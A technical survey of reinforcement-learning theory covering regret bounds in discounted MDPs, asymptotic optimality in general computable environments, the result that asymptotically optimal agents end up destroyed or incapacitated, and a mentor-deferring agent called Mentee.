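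No algorithm can do much better. He et al. construct a ring of S pairs of states, where one state in each pair gives reward 0 and the other gives reward 1. In a 0-reward state, every action has about the same small chance of moving the agent to the 1-reward state, but one action's chance is very slightly higher. They make this advantage smaller for longer runs, so that the agent needs much of the run to find the better action. Every algorithm has expected summed gaps of order √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 on some ring of this kind, when T is large enough. The agent can get from any state on the ring to any other, so the worst case for this criterion contains no irreversible actions and its difficulty is purely statistical.

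### Why a low sum requires the agent to take the risk

Optimism can lead an agent into traps, because an untried action keeps its estimate of 1/(1 − γ) until the agent tries it. Take the earlier choice between a safe action that pays 1/2 and an untried one that leads forever to reward 1 or forever to reward 0, depending on the environment. With γ = 0.99, UCBVI-γ estimates the untried action's value at 100. Its estimate for the safe action is 0.5 now, plus 0.99 × 100 for the chance to try the other action next, plus a bonus. Once the bonus falls below about 0.5, the safe action's estimate drops below 100 and the agent takes the untried action.

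Low γ-regret requires this behaviour. If the agent avoids the action for 1,000,000 steps in the good environment, it earns 0.5 per step against a target of 1, so its γ-regret is 500,000. If it tries the action at step one in the bad environment, its γ-regret is 0.5 at that step and zero afterwards. Ordinary regret is 500,000 in both cases.

Since the two environments look alike until the agent tries the action, any algorithm whose γ-regret is sublinear in both must eventually try it. Doing so solves the problem under γ-regret, although the problem is unsolvable under ordinary regret. Someone who considers a lasting disaster as bad as a lasting missed opportunity would not accept this solution, because the agent still loses 1/2 per step in the bad environment even though its γ-regret there is low.

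### Better bounds since 2023

The bounds above describe very long runs. The full bound for UCBVI-γ also has terms that grow more slowly than √T but are enormous at first, and it reaches the best possible rate only after about S³A²/(1 − γ)⁴ steps. With ten states, ten actions and γ = 0.99, that is 10¹³ steps. Later work has mostly tried to shorten this initial period.

Ji and Li's algorithm stores only tables of estimates, which take memory of order SA, while a full model of the environment takes S²A. It changes its policy only when the estimates have moved substantially, because in a run without resets a hasty change can affect everything that follows. The number of steps it needs to reach the best rate grows in proportion to SA, but also to the thirteenth power of 1/(1 − γ). For the small example this gives 10²⁸ steps, far more than UCBVI-γ needs. The "short burn-in time" in the paper's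 title is an advantage only when there are very many states and actions relative to the horizon.

In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) have the agent plan with a weighted average of the estimated reward and a measure of its own uncertainty, instead of adding a bonus to the estimated reward. The weight on uncertainty falls as the agent gathers data, so an unreliable reward estimate has little influence early on. The additional term in their bound is only S²A/(1 − γ)², and the algorithm reaches the best rate after about S³A/(1 − γ) steps.

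Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, prove a bound that adapts to how random the environment is. Their algorithm, FOCUS, recalculates its whole plan each time the number of tries of some action in some state doubles. With high probability its γ-regret is at most of order

√(SA · Var) + ΓHSA

up to logarithmic factors. Var is the sum, over the steps of the run, of the variance in V* across the possible next states. H is an upper limit on the difference in V* between the best and the worst state, and Γ is the largest number of states to which one action can lead. If every action has a certain outcome, Var is zero and the bound hardly grows with T. Heaven or Hell is such an environment, with three states, two actions and H = 100, so the bound is of order 600 for any length of run. The agent's ordinary regret if it chooses wrongly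 is T.

| Algorithm | Bound on summed value gaps in long runs | Steps needed to reach that rate, for S = A = 10 and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning (Liu and Su) | √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^2.5 | never reaches the best rate |
| UCBVI-γ (He and colleagues) | √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 | 10¹³ |
| Q-SlowSwitch-Adv (Ji and Li) | √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 | 10²⁸ |
| EUBRL (Ma and Lee) | √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5 | 10⁶ |
| FOCUS (Zamir and colleagues) | √(SA · Var)/(1 − γ) | 10⁶ |

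The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. In the last row, the bound on γ-regret is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) to put it on the same scale as the others. All five results cover multichain MDPs.

Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that γ-regret may look weak because it follows the agent's own trajectory, but they point out that this is what makes sublinear bounds possible without assumptions about the environment. They also show when a low γ-regret implies a low ordinary one. Suppose the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that it is communicating apart from some states that the agent is bound to leave for good. Then

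ordinary regret ≤ (1 − γ) · W · T + γ-regret

where W is the difference in V* between the best and the worst state, and ordinary regret here compares the agent's rewards with the best long-run average. In such an MDP, W stays below a fixed limit however patient the agent is, because from the worst state the agent can always make its way back to the better ones. Setting γ = 1 − 1/T reduces the first term to W, and the two regrets are then nearly the same. In Heaven or Hell, W is 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The first term therefore equals T for every γ, and the inequality says nothing useful.

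For weakly communicating MDPs, this approach gives a strong result for ordinary regret. Let h be the most that the starting state can change total long-run reward. FOCUS reaches the best possible regret rate after about h²S³A steps, without knowing h in advance. The only earlier algorithm that was both practical and optimal needed h¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps. If h, S and A all equal ten, that is a million steps for FOCUS compared with 10⁷⁰ for the earlier algorithm.

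Progress on ordinary regret has not extended to multichain MDPs in the same way. Plaut and colleagues prove a sublinear bound for these MDPs, but their agent can ask a mentor for help.

Q-learning without bonuses has a weaker guarantee. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves the first regret bound for it in discounted MDPs. If the agent explores by choosing random actions at a slowly falling rate, its regret grows at most about as fast as T^0.9. After a million steps that is around 250,000, compared with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants. The analysis assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy the algorithm might use. This rules out traps, so the result does not apply to the environments where a lenient criterion matters most.

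### Counting the bad steps

An older measure is the sample complexity of exploration, which Sham Kakade introduced in a 2003 thesis. It counts the steps at which the value gap exceeds a chosen tolerance ε, no matter by how much. An algorithm does well if, with high probability, the count over the whole infinite run stays below a limit that grows only polynomially with S, A, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ).

A finite limit is possible because an optimistic agent cannot keep making serious mistakes without learning from them. The value gap is at most the expected discounted sum of the one-step errors on the agent's path ahead. If every such error were below ε(1 − γ), the sum would be less than ε. A gap above ε therefore means that the agent has a real chance of soon reaching a state and action with a larger error, which must be one it has tried too few times. Each such visit adds an observation, and each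 of the SA state-action pairs needs only a limited number of observations before its error is small enough, so the agent eventually stops taking bad steps.

A trap does not upset this reasoning, since the agent stops making bad steps once it is inside. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99, let ε = 1 on the scale where a steady reward of 1 is worth 100. A fall late in the run produces 459 bad steps, all of them at or before the fall, and a fall at step one produces a single bad step. Both numbers are tiny compared with what the theorems allow. Ma and Lee prove a limit of order

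SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²)

which nearly matches the best possible. For ten states and ten actions it permits more than 100,000,000 bad steps, and an agent can meet it easily while falling into a trap on the way.

Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used an average instead of a count. Their average loss takes the difference at each step between V*(s_t) and the discounted reward the agent goes on to receive, and averages it over the run. If an agent falls at step 500,000 out of 1,000,000, its average loss is 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01, although it earned nothing for half of the run.

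The count and the sum can rank agents differently. An agent with a few very large gaps may have a lower count but a higher sum than one with many moderate gaps. The count also covers the whole future. Liu and Su note that an agent could perform as well as possible for its first T steps and still have a very high count because of what it does later.

It is nevertheless possible to convert a limit on the count into a limit on the sum. Let N(ε) be the limit on the number of bad steps. Each bad step costs at most 1/(1 − γ), and each of the other steps costs at most ε. He and colleagues conclude that

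summed value gaps ≤ N(ε)/(1 − γ) + Tε

A small ε reduces the second term but increases the first. If N(ε) is proportional to 1/ε², the best choice of ε gives summed gaps of order T^(2/3). The early algorithm R-max has a limit proportional to 1/ε³, which gives T^(3/4), and delayed Q-learning has one proportional to 1/ε⁴, which gives T^(4/5). In any finite MDP, all three sums grow more slowly than T.

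The direct proof for UCBVI-γ gives √T, which is better than T^(2/3) by a factor of T^(1/6), or ten after a million steps. The conversion loses this factor because it counts every bad step as having the maximum gap, even if its gap was barely above ε. Liu and Su observe that a limit on the number of bad steps that held for all tolerances at once would avoid most of this loss. One could then count each step at roughly its actual gap, and the sum would again grow as √T.

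### Judging the policy from the starting state

He et al. warn that low regret under their definition, which sums value gaps, and a low count of bad steps are "not sufficient to ensure a good policy being learned", because an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and nothing will return it to the start. They regard this as the fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted MDPs.

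Moulin and Neu (2023), in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming*, go further and doubt whether this kind of regret is worth minimizing at all, unless strong assumptions exclude traps. They point out that a policy that enters a trap immediately has a constant regret of order 1/(1 − γ), even if another policy would have earned 1 at every step. (This is the 100 in the first row of the earlier table. A fall that comes later can cost up to 1/(1 − γ)², which is still constant.)

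Their alternative evaluates every policy from the starting state. If π_t is the agent's policy at step t, the regret is the expected value of

Σ (1 − γ)[V*(start) − V^{π_t}(start)]

where "start" is a state drawn from a fixed initial distribution. It does not matter for this sum where the agent happens to be at step t. In Heaven or Hell, a policy that begins with the wrong action costs 1 for every step on which the agent holds it, including the steps it spends in hell.

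A low value of this sum does ensure that the agent has learned a good policy. If we pick a step at random and keep the policy from that step, its expected shortfall when run from the start is the regret divided by T. For a finite MDP, Moulin and Neu's algorithm has regret of order S√(AT)/(1 − γ). With ten states, ten actions and γ = 0.99, the expected shortfall after ten billion steps is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

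The algorithm relies on a reset action that can return the agent to the start at any time. It resets with probability 1 − γ at each step, so with γ = 0.99 a visit to hell lasts 100 steps on average. Moulin and Neu explain that resets are necessary in general. If the agent leaves the states near the start and can never return, it sees the important part of the environment only once, which is too little to learn from.

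Without resets, even a perfect score under this measure could be of no use to the agent. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that chooses wrongly learns from its first reward which action was right. It can adopt the correct policy for the starting state at step two, and its regret then stays at 1 for the rest of the run. But the agent is already in hell, where that policy earns nothing.

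## Asymptotic optimality in unrestricted environments

The proofs for finite MDPs assume that an optimistic agent corrects its estimates because it keeps meeting the same states and actions. Many tasks offer no such repetition. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversation partner never returns to the same state. Theorists therefore also study environments in which the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history. They usually assume only that the environment is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities. Such an environment may behave one way for a million steps and then change permanently.

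This class is so large that Leike thinks concrete rates of learning are probably impossible. The criterion for it, asymptotic optimality, requires only that an agent's value gap go to zero in every environment of the class, however long that takes.

### Three versions of the criterion

With h_t for the history before step t, the value gap is V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t). Both values lie between 0 and 1 here, because theorists divide them by the total discount weight of the remaining steps. (Without that division every value would shrink to zero over time, and every agent would pass.) Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define a strong and a weak version. Strong asymptotic optimality requires

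V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 with probability 1

and weak asymptotic optimality requires

(1/t) · Σ [V\*(h_k) − V^π(h_k)] → 0 with probability 1

where the sum runs from k = 1 to t. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use a third version, optimality in mean:

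E[V\*(h_t) − V^π(h_t)] → 0

Here serious mistakes may also go on forever, but their probability must go to zero. Strong optimality implies both of the other criteria, neither of which implies the other.

In all three formulas, V\* starts from the history the agent's own choices produced, so once again an agent in a trap has no value gap. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal on the two Heaven or Hell environments. Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent would count as optimal even if its own policy had led it into a "hell" state, and they thought this unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

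A two-armed bandit shows how the versions differ. In the one that Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use for this purpose, the better arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the worse arm pays 1 with probability 1/3. Strong optimality requires the probability of pulling the better arm to approach 1. Weak optimality only requires the share of pulls that go to the better arm to approach 1. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that the agent knows which arm is better, but keeps testing the other one by one of these rules:

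| When the agent pulls the worse arm | Weak | In mean | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With probability 1% at every step | no | no | no |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | yes | no | no |
| Twice in a row, starting at step t with probability 1/t | yes | yes | no |
| Once, at step t with probability 1/t | yes | yes | yes |

The fixed schedule in the second row leads to 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, and the rule in the last row leads to about 14. The two agents lose similar amounts of reward, but only the agent in the last row is strongly optimal, because the value gap measures what the agent can expect before it draws its action. On the fixed schedule, a bad pull at step 524,288 is certain. It lowers the next expected reward by 1/3, which has a weight of 0.01, so the gap is 0.0033 and is no smaller at any later scheduled pull. Under the last rule, the agent never stops testing,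 but its gap at step t is at most 1/(3t). The agent that pulls twice in a row fails because its first bad pull makes the next one certain, so its gap keeps returning to 0.0033, though ever more rarely.

### What Lattimore and Hutter ruled out

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount function, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal on the class of all deterministic computable environments.

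The proof starts with an environment in which the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0. With γ = 0.99, 29 consecutive steps carry a quarter of the discount weight, so an agent about to take "down" 29 times in a row has a value of at most 3/8, when it could have 1/2. A strongly optimal agent must therefore stop doing this after some step T. A second environment is identical until T, but after T, taking "down" 29 times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent sees no difference between the two environments, so it never unlocks the reward. Its value stays at most 1/2, while the best policy has a value of about 3/4.

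This argument covers only deterministic policies. Lattimore and Hutter define a policy as a function that assigns a single action to each history, so in a deterministic environment the agent's whole future is fixed and T is a definite number. An agent that randomises need not have such a T. Suppose it takes "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/29), deciding afresh each time. That probability goes to zero, but the chance of 29 "downs" in a row falls only about as fast as 1/t, so the agent is certain to complete infinitely many such runs and will find the hidden reward. It would learn very slowly, because the probability of "down" drops below 1% only at step 10⁵⁸. In 2016 Leike and colleagues listed strong optimality for randomised policies as an open question. Cohen and colleagues answered it in 2019 with an agent called Inq, which is strongly optimal under geometric discounting, the usual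 kind with a constant γ. The two theorems are compatible because Inq chooses its actions partly at random.

Whether a policy can be weakly optimal depends on how the agent discounts. Under geometric discounting, the effective horizon stays the same. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) for step k, it grows in proportion to the agent's age: at step t, half of the remaining weight lies in the next t steps. Again considering only deterministic policies, Lattimore and Hutter proved that none is weakly optimal for these weights. In their construction, the usual action gives a reward of 1/2. Another action gives 1/4 until the agent has taken it at every step from some t to 2t, after which it gives 1. An agent that stops running such long experiments can miss this higher reward and keep a gap of at least 1/8. If it continues running them, each one takes up half of the agent's steps so far and raises the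 average gap back to at least 1/64.

A weakly optimal agent does exist for geometric discounting. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one consistent with its history were true. At each step t it also has a probability of 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts log t steps, which adds up to only about 95 random steps in the first million. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, and each then has some fixed chance of reproducing the best plan by luck. If the agent's current model is wrong about that plan, the agent will eventually see the evidence. However, the guarantee has little bearing on any actual run. With γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps of a plan carry 99% of the discount weight, and bursts don't reach that length until about step 10¹⁹⁹.

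No program can run this agent on the full class. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal there, because if a program computes the policy, another program can compute an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy takes. Cohen and colleagues remark that a simple modification extends the result to randomised policies in the strong case. For instance, the environment can reward whichever of two actions the policy is less likely to take, so the agent can expect at most half of the available reward at every step, which also rules out weak optimality.

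Two results make this obstacle less severe. Lattimore and Hutter point out that their algorithm becomes computable, given a source of random numbers, on smaller classes such as deterministic finite MDPs with rational rewards. For the full class, Leike constructs a weakly optimal agent that is "limit computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at the agent's next action that eventually settles on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

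### How agents can explore forever

Most of the other agents in this field are Bayesian. They start with a prior that gives every environment in the class positive probability, and update it to a posterior after each observation. The posterior probability of the true environment never falls to zero. The agent's predictions about the consequences of its own policy become accurate, but its predictions about actions it never takes may stay wrong.

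For this reason, maximising expected reward under the posterior is not enough. Hutter's agent AIXI does this with a prior over all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved that such agents eventually judge their current strategy good enough and stop exploring, although Hutter had expected AIXI to be optimal. If the environment then changes in a part they no longer visit, their value gap can stay at 1/2 forever. Leike concludes that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon. Isolated random steps, as in the bandit, can miss an opportunity that takes many steps to reach.

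Three algorithms add this kind of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Geometric discounting meets the conditions of all three.

| Agent | Guarantee | Condition on the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | in mean | none |
| BayesExp | weak | grows more slowly than t |
| Inq | strong | stays below a fixed limit |

#### Thompson sampling

In the version of Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues analyse, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

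Leike explains why this works by grouping the environments the agent might draw according to what they predict. Drawing an environment does no harm if its best policy is also nearly best in the true environment. Other environments predict more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent draws one of these, it tries the corresponding policy, receives less reward than predicted, and lowers that environment's probability. Environments that predict too little reward are harder to rule out, because their best policy may perform exactly as predicted. But the agent also keeps drawing good environments, including the true one, and then earns more than is possible under the pessimistic ones. Over time, only environments that are harmless to draw keep a substantial probability.

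This reasoning is easy to make exact when environments are deterministic. In random environments, disappointing rewards may just be bad luck, so the published proof takes another route. The agent has a lasting chance of following the best policy of every environment that remains plausible. If a plausible environment and the true one disagreed about what such a policy earns, the disagreement would show up in the agent's own experience, where prediction errors vanish. Eventually the drawn environment ρ and the true environment μ therefore assign nearly the same value, within some small δ, both to μ's best policy and to ρ's. Then

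best value in μ ≤ value of μ's best policy in ρ + δ ≤ best value in ρ + δ ≤ value of ρ's best policy in μ + 2δ

The agent follows the last policy, so its gap is at most 2δ with probability approaching 1. This gives optimality in mean.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, for the same reason as the agent that pulls the worse arm twice in a row. Leike and colleagues describe an environment where the agent can keep collecting 1/2 per step or take a two-step detour that might have become available in the meantime. The agent has to try the detour infinitely often. After the first step, turning back would be better, but the agent has committed to its sampled policy for a whole horizon. With γ = 0.99 this causes a gap of at least 0.005 each time. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues call it weakly optimal in both of their papers,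 but they cite the 2016 proof, which establishes only optimality in mean.

Exploration of this kind can lose a lot of reward early on. Leike and colleagues consider a bandit with one arm that always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.999, and 1,000 other arms, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward with γ = 0.99 chooses the 0.999 arm forever, so it always gets 0.001 less per step than it could. Thompson sampling finds the best arm, but it has to try about 500 arms on average. Even if it dropped each bad arm after a single pull, it would need about 500,000 steps to match the first agent's total reward.

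#### BayesExp

BayesExp separates learning from collecting reward. It measures learning by information gain, which is how much the posterior changes. If the agent considers two environments equally likely, an observation that rules one out yields 1 bit, and one that shifts the odds to 90:10 yields 0.53 bits. The agent can predict how much a plan is likely to change its beliefs, though not in which direction.

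At each step, BayesExp calculates the most information it can expect to gain within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it follows the most informative plan for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the plan with the highest expected reward. The threshold slowly falls to zero. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, presents this as a way to get "bursts of exploration" when the agent's beliefs call for them, without adding random actions.

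The average gap closes because the agent can learn only a limited amount. An agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely environments can expect to gain at most 10 bits of information over its lifetime. At a threshold of 0.01 bits, it can expect at most 1,000 bursts of exploration. If each lasts 459 steps, they take up 459,000 steps, a negligible share of a long enough run. Between bursts, the agent would learn little from any plan, so its predictions about every plan must already be nearly right, and the plan it considers best is nearly the best. The horizon must grow more slowly than t because otherwise the bursts would take up a lasting share of the agent's time. The gap can still be large during a burst. BayesExp is deterministic, so Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rules out strong optimality.

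#### Inq

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, also looks for information, but it never commits itself to a burst. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each being the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain G from its starting point. At every step the agent may begin an expedition or continue one that could have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. It takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

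min{1/(m²(m + 1)), ηG}

where η is a constant, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. The second makes the agent less likely to explore when there is less to learn.

To complete an expedition of m steps, the agent has to choose it m times in a row. For three steps, the probability of choosing it is at most 1/36 each time, so the chance of completing it is at most about 1 in 47,000, unless other plans happen to prescribe the same actions. For ten steps, the chance of completing it is about 4 in 10³¹. Cohen and colleagues admit that this may seem inefficient, but they explain that if the agent were locked into long expeditions, its value would plummet infinitely often.

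The agent's expected total information gain is finite, because the prior leaves only a finite amount to learn. If some m-step expedition continued to yield at least a fixed amount of information, the agent would keep a fixed chance of completing it, and the expected total gain would be infinite. The expected gain from every expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Since even the most informative m-step plan eventually yields almost no new information, the agent's predictions for all m-step plans approach the truth. If m steps cover nearly all of the discount weight, the agent can identify a nearly optimal plan and will almost certainly follow it for all m steps. The gap then goes to zero with probability 1.

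The last part of the argument requires a bounded horizon. If the horizon kept growing, the agent would have to predict ever further ahead and might never catch up. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with a single source of reward, an approximate version of Inq performed about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On a 20 × 20 grid it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which often sampled a hypothesis that placed the reward beyond its planning range and then moved at random. All the agents planned only six steps ahead, so the experiment gives some evidence about the value of seeking information but doesn't test the limit theorem.

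### Making the best of the situation

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can be "not very useful". Their example is an agent that "commits suicide" on its first step and receives a reward of 0 from then on, whatever it does. They defend the criterion by arguing that nobody can guarantee bounded regret across many environments with different traps, but that one can still demand that an agent "make the best of whatever situation it finds itself in" by eventually identifying the best policy from there.

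AIXI fails to meet this demand, as does any agent that stops learning too soon. An agent whose first action destroys it in one environment, and which then repeats a fixed action, would also fail, because in some other computable environment the same first action is harmless and there is still plenty to learn. But a policy that takes any first action and then runs Inq is strongly optimal on the whole class, since whatever follows the first step is again a computable environment. The same is true of any fixed number of reckless steps at the start.

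Leike nevertheless regards asymptotic optimality as the only criterion for unrestricted environments that is both achievable and worth achieving. Every policy satisfies Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy do at least as well in all environments and better in at least one. Whether a policy maximises expected reward under a prior depends on the prior chosen, and an agent cannot achieve sublinear ordinary regret unless it can recover from its mistakes. Leike also warns that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and even forces it to explore them, because a trap might contain "hidden treasure". In 2020, Cohen and colleagues proved, under an assumption about the true environment, that an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

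## Why asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated

An asymptotically optimal agent can never rule out that some neglected plan leads to a large reward. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and colleagues used this observation to prove a theorem. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its environment satisfies one assumption, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, this means that the agent either is destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation.

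Algorithms that aim for low regret also fall into traps, but asymptotic optimality is a much weaker demand.

### Accessible events and the No Heaven assumption

An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which a robot falls off a cliff. A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the robot near the edge, and it is decidable if a program can recognise it. An event E is accessible infinitely often if there are a computable deterministic policy π_E, a decidable context τ, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that τ occurs infinitely often and

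P(E happens within k steps | h_t, π_E) ≥ ε for every history h_t in τ

If the robot passes the cliff every day, and walking forward for 20 steps would give it a 10% chance of falling, then its fall is accessible infinitely often, with k = 20 and ε = 0.1. If somebody fences off every cliff, the fall becomes inaccessible.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The theorem holds for any definition, and also for events unrelated to the agent's survival.

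The assumption about the environment is called No Heaven:

lim sup V^π(h_t) < 1 with probability 1

Here V^π(h_t) is the agent's value in the true environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent may receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but its value must not keep returning arbitrarily close to 1. A steady reward of 0.999 satisfies the assumption. If the agent earns 1 at every step, the assumption fails, and the agent could safely stop exploring because nothing better exists. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep trying everything even when the assumption fails.

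### Why the agent has to keep trying everything

The proof compares the true environment μ with an imaginary environment ν. For any computable policy π and any decidable context C that keeps recurring, the agent makes one "try" each time it follows π for m steps from C. ν behaves exactly like μ until the agent has made n tries, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Because ν is computable, the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.

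Suppose a try takes a single action, and the agent stops after n − 1 tries. Its history is equally consistent with μ and ν. But in ν, whenever C recurs, one more try would have a value of 1, while the agent's value stays below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap between these values never closes, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument holds for every n, so the agent must keep trying forever.

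The conclusion also holds if the agent randomises. It could keep a small chance of trying again, but on any history where it never does, that chance must shrink to zero, and the gap in ν remains.

Longer plans need a further argument because of discounting. With γ = 0.99, a heaven that begins after 100 unrewarded steps is worth only 0.37, so an agent that earns 0.5 per step could reasonably ignore it. Cohen and colleagues therefore argue by induction. If the agent completes the first m − 1 steps of the plan infinitely often, it is one action away from heaven in ν each time. That action is worth 1 for any discount factor, so the agent must also complete the last step infinitely often.

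To prove the theorem, suppose destruction is accessible infinitely often. The agent then follows π_E for k steps from τ infinitely often. It survives each separate attempt with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

For weakly optimal agents, the context must recur "regularly", which Cohen and colleagues define as on a share of all steps that does not shrink to zero. The event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Suppose a danger is available only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A strongly optimal agent has to keep taking the risk, but a weakly optimal one may refuse every time, because the resulting gaps from optimal value occur on a vanishing share of steps. The argument for weakly optimal agents also covers optimality in mean, because the expected gap cannot go to zero if there is a positive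 probability that the gap persists on a non-vanishing share of steps.

### A lever with a 1% risk

Suppose an agent can pull a lever at any step, and each pull has a 1% chance of destroying it. The agent survives n pulls with probability 0.99ⁿ. As Cohen and colleagues noted when they introduced Inq, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t still explores infinitely often. The table shows how many steps it takes for the expected number of pulls to reach n if the agent pulls the lever with probability 1/t or 1/√t, ignoring the chance that it is destroyed first.

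| Pulls | Chance of survival | Steps needed at rate 1/√t | Steps needed at rate 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 33 | 12,000 |
| 69 | 50% | 1,200 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | 37% | 2,600 | 10⁴³ |
| 459 | 1% | 53,000 | 10¹⁹⁹ |

Both rates go to zero, so both are compatible with a vanishing value gap. The theorem therefore gives no timescale for the agent's destruction. At the slower rate, the agent has an 87% chance of surviving its first million steps, and its expected lifetime is infinite even though it is certain to be destroyed.

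### When the theorem is less bleak than it sounds

An agent can count as incapacitated without losing any of its abilities. Suppose the lever is changed so that pull number n destroys the agent with probability 1/(n + 1)², which is 1/4 for the first pull, 1/9 for the second and so on. An agent that pulls it forever survives with probability 1/2. If it survives, it counts as incapacitated because no fixed chance of destruction remains. An agent that moves permanently to a safe place where it earns 0.9 per step also counts as incapacitated, though it keeps all its abilities.

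Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about the world, not part of the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover a danger that arises only once, such as the choice in Heaven or Hell.

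The conclusion also depends on demanding good performance in every computable environment. A commenter on Cohen's post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* objected that this class includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows that they won't change could do well with far less exploration. Cohen replied that one can only be "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The reply shows that exploration is risky even under realistic uncertainty, but the proof that an agent must try everything still relies on the extreme cases.

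Wei Dai asked in the same discussion why the lesson was not just to prefer Bayesian agents like AIXI, which may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that stops exploring, with γ = 0.9. A safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% probability that it will always give 0. Trying this action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent sticks with the safe action.

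Cohen accepted that a Bayesian agent handles this trade-off less badly than an asymptotically optimal one. But how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, and nothing guarantees that it explores the right amount. Rohin Shah thought some exploration could still be safe. An agent with a good model can explore where it is uncertain about the reward but confident that no permanent harm will follow, as a person does when trying an unfamiliar food.

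### Leaving exploration to a mentor

In response, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. At each step, either the mentor chooses the action or Mentee takes the one with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The mentor can be any person or existing program that would not carry out dangerous plans, even if it is not an expert and could not recognise such plans.

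Mentee is uncertain about both the environment and the mentor's policy. Let G(m, k) be the information it expected to gain, as of k steps ago, from letting the mentor act for m steps. It defers with probability

Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)}

where η is a constant and the sum runs over all m and all k below m. This adapts Inq's exploration rule, with the mentor's likely behaviour in place of the most informative plan.

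If the effective horizon stays bounded, Mentee has two guarantees, both with probability 1. Its probability of deferring goes to zero, and

lim inf [V^Mentee(h_t) − V^mentor(h_t)] ≥ 0

so in the long run its value at least matches the mentor's. The first guarantee holds for the same reason that Inq's exploration dies out. Once Mentee has little left to learn from the mentor, it accurately predicts the results of both the mentor's policy and its own. If both predictions are within δ of the truth, then choosing the policy with the higher prediction costs at most 2δ compared with the mentor. Mentee can also do better than the mentor, which pure imitation would not allow.

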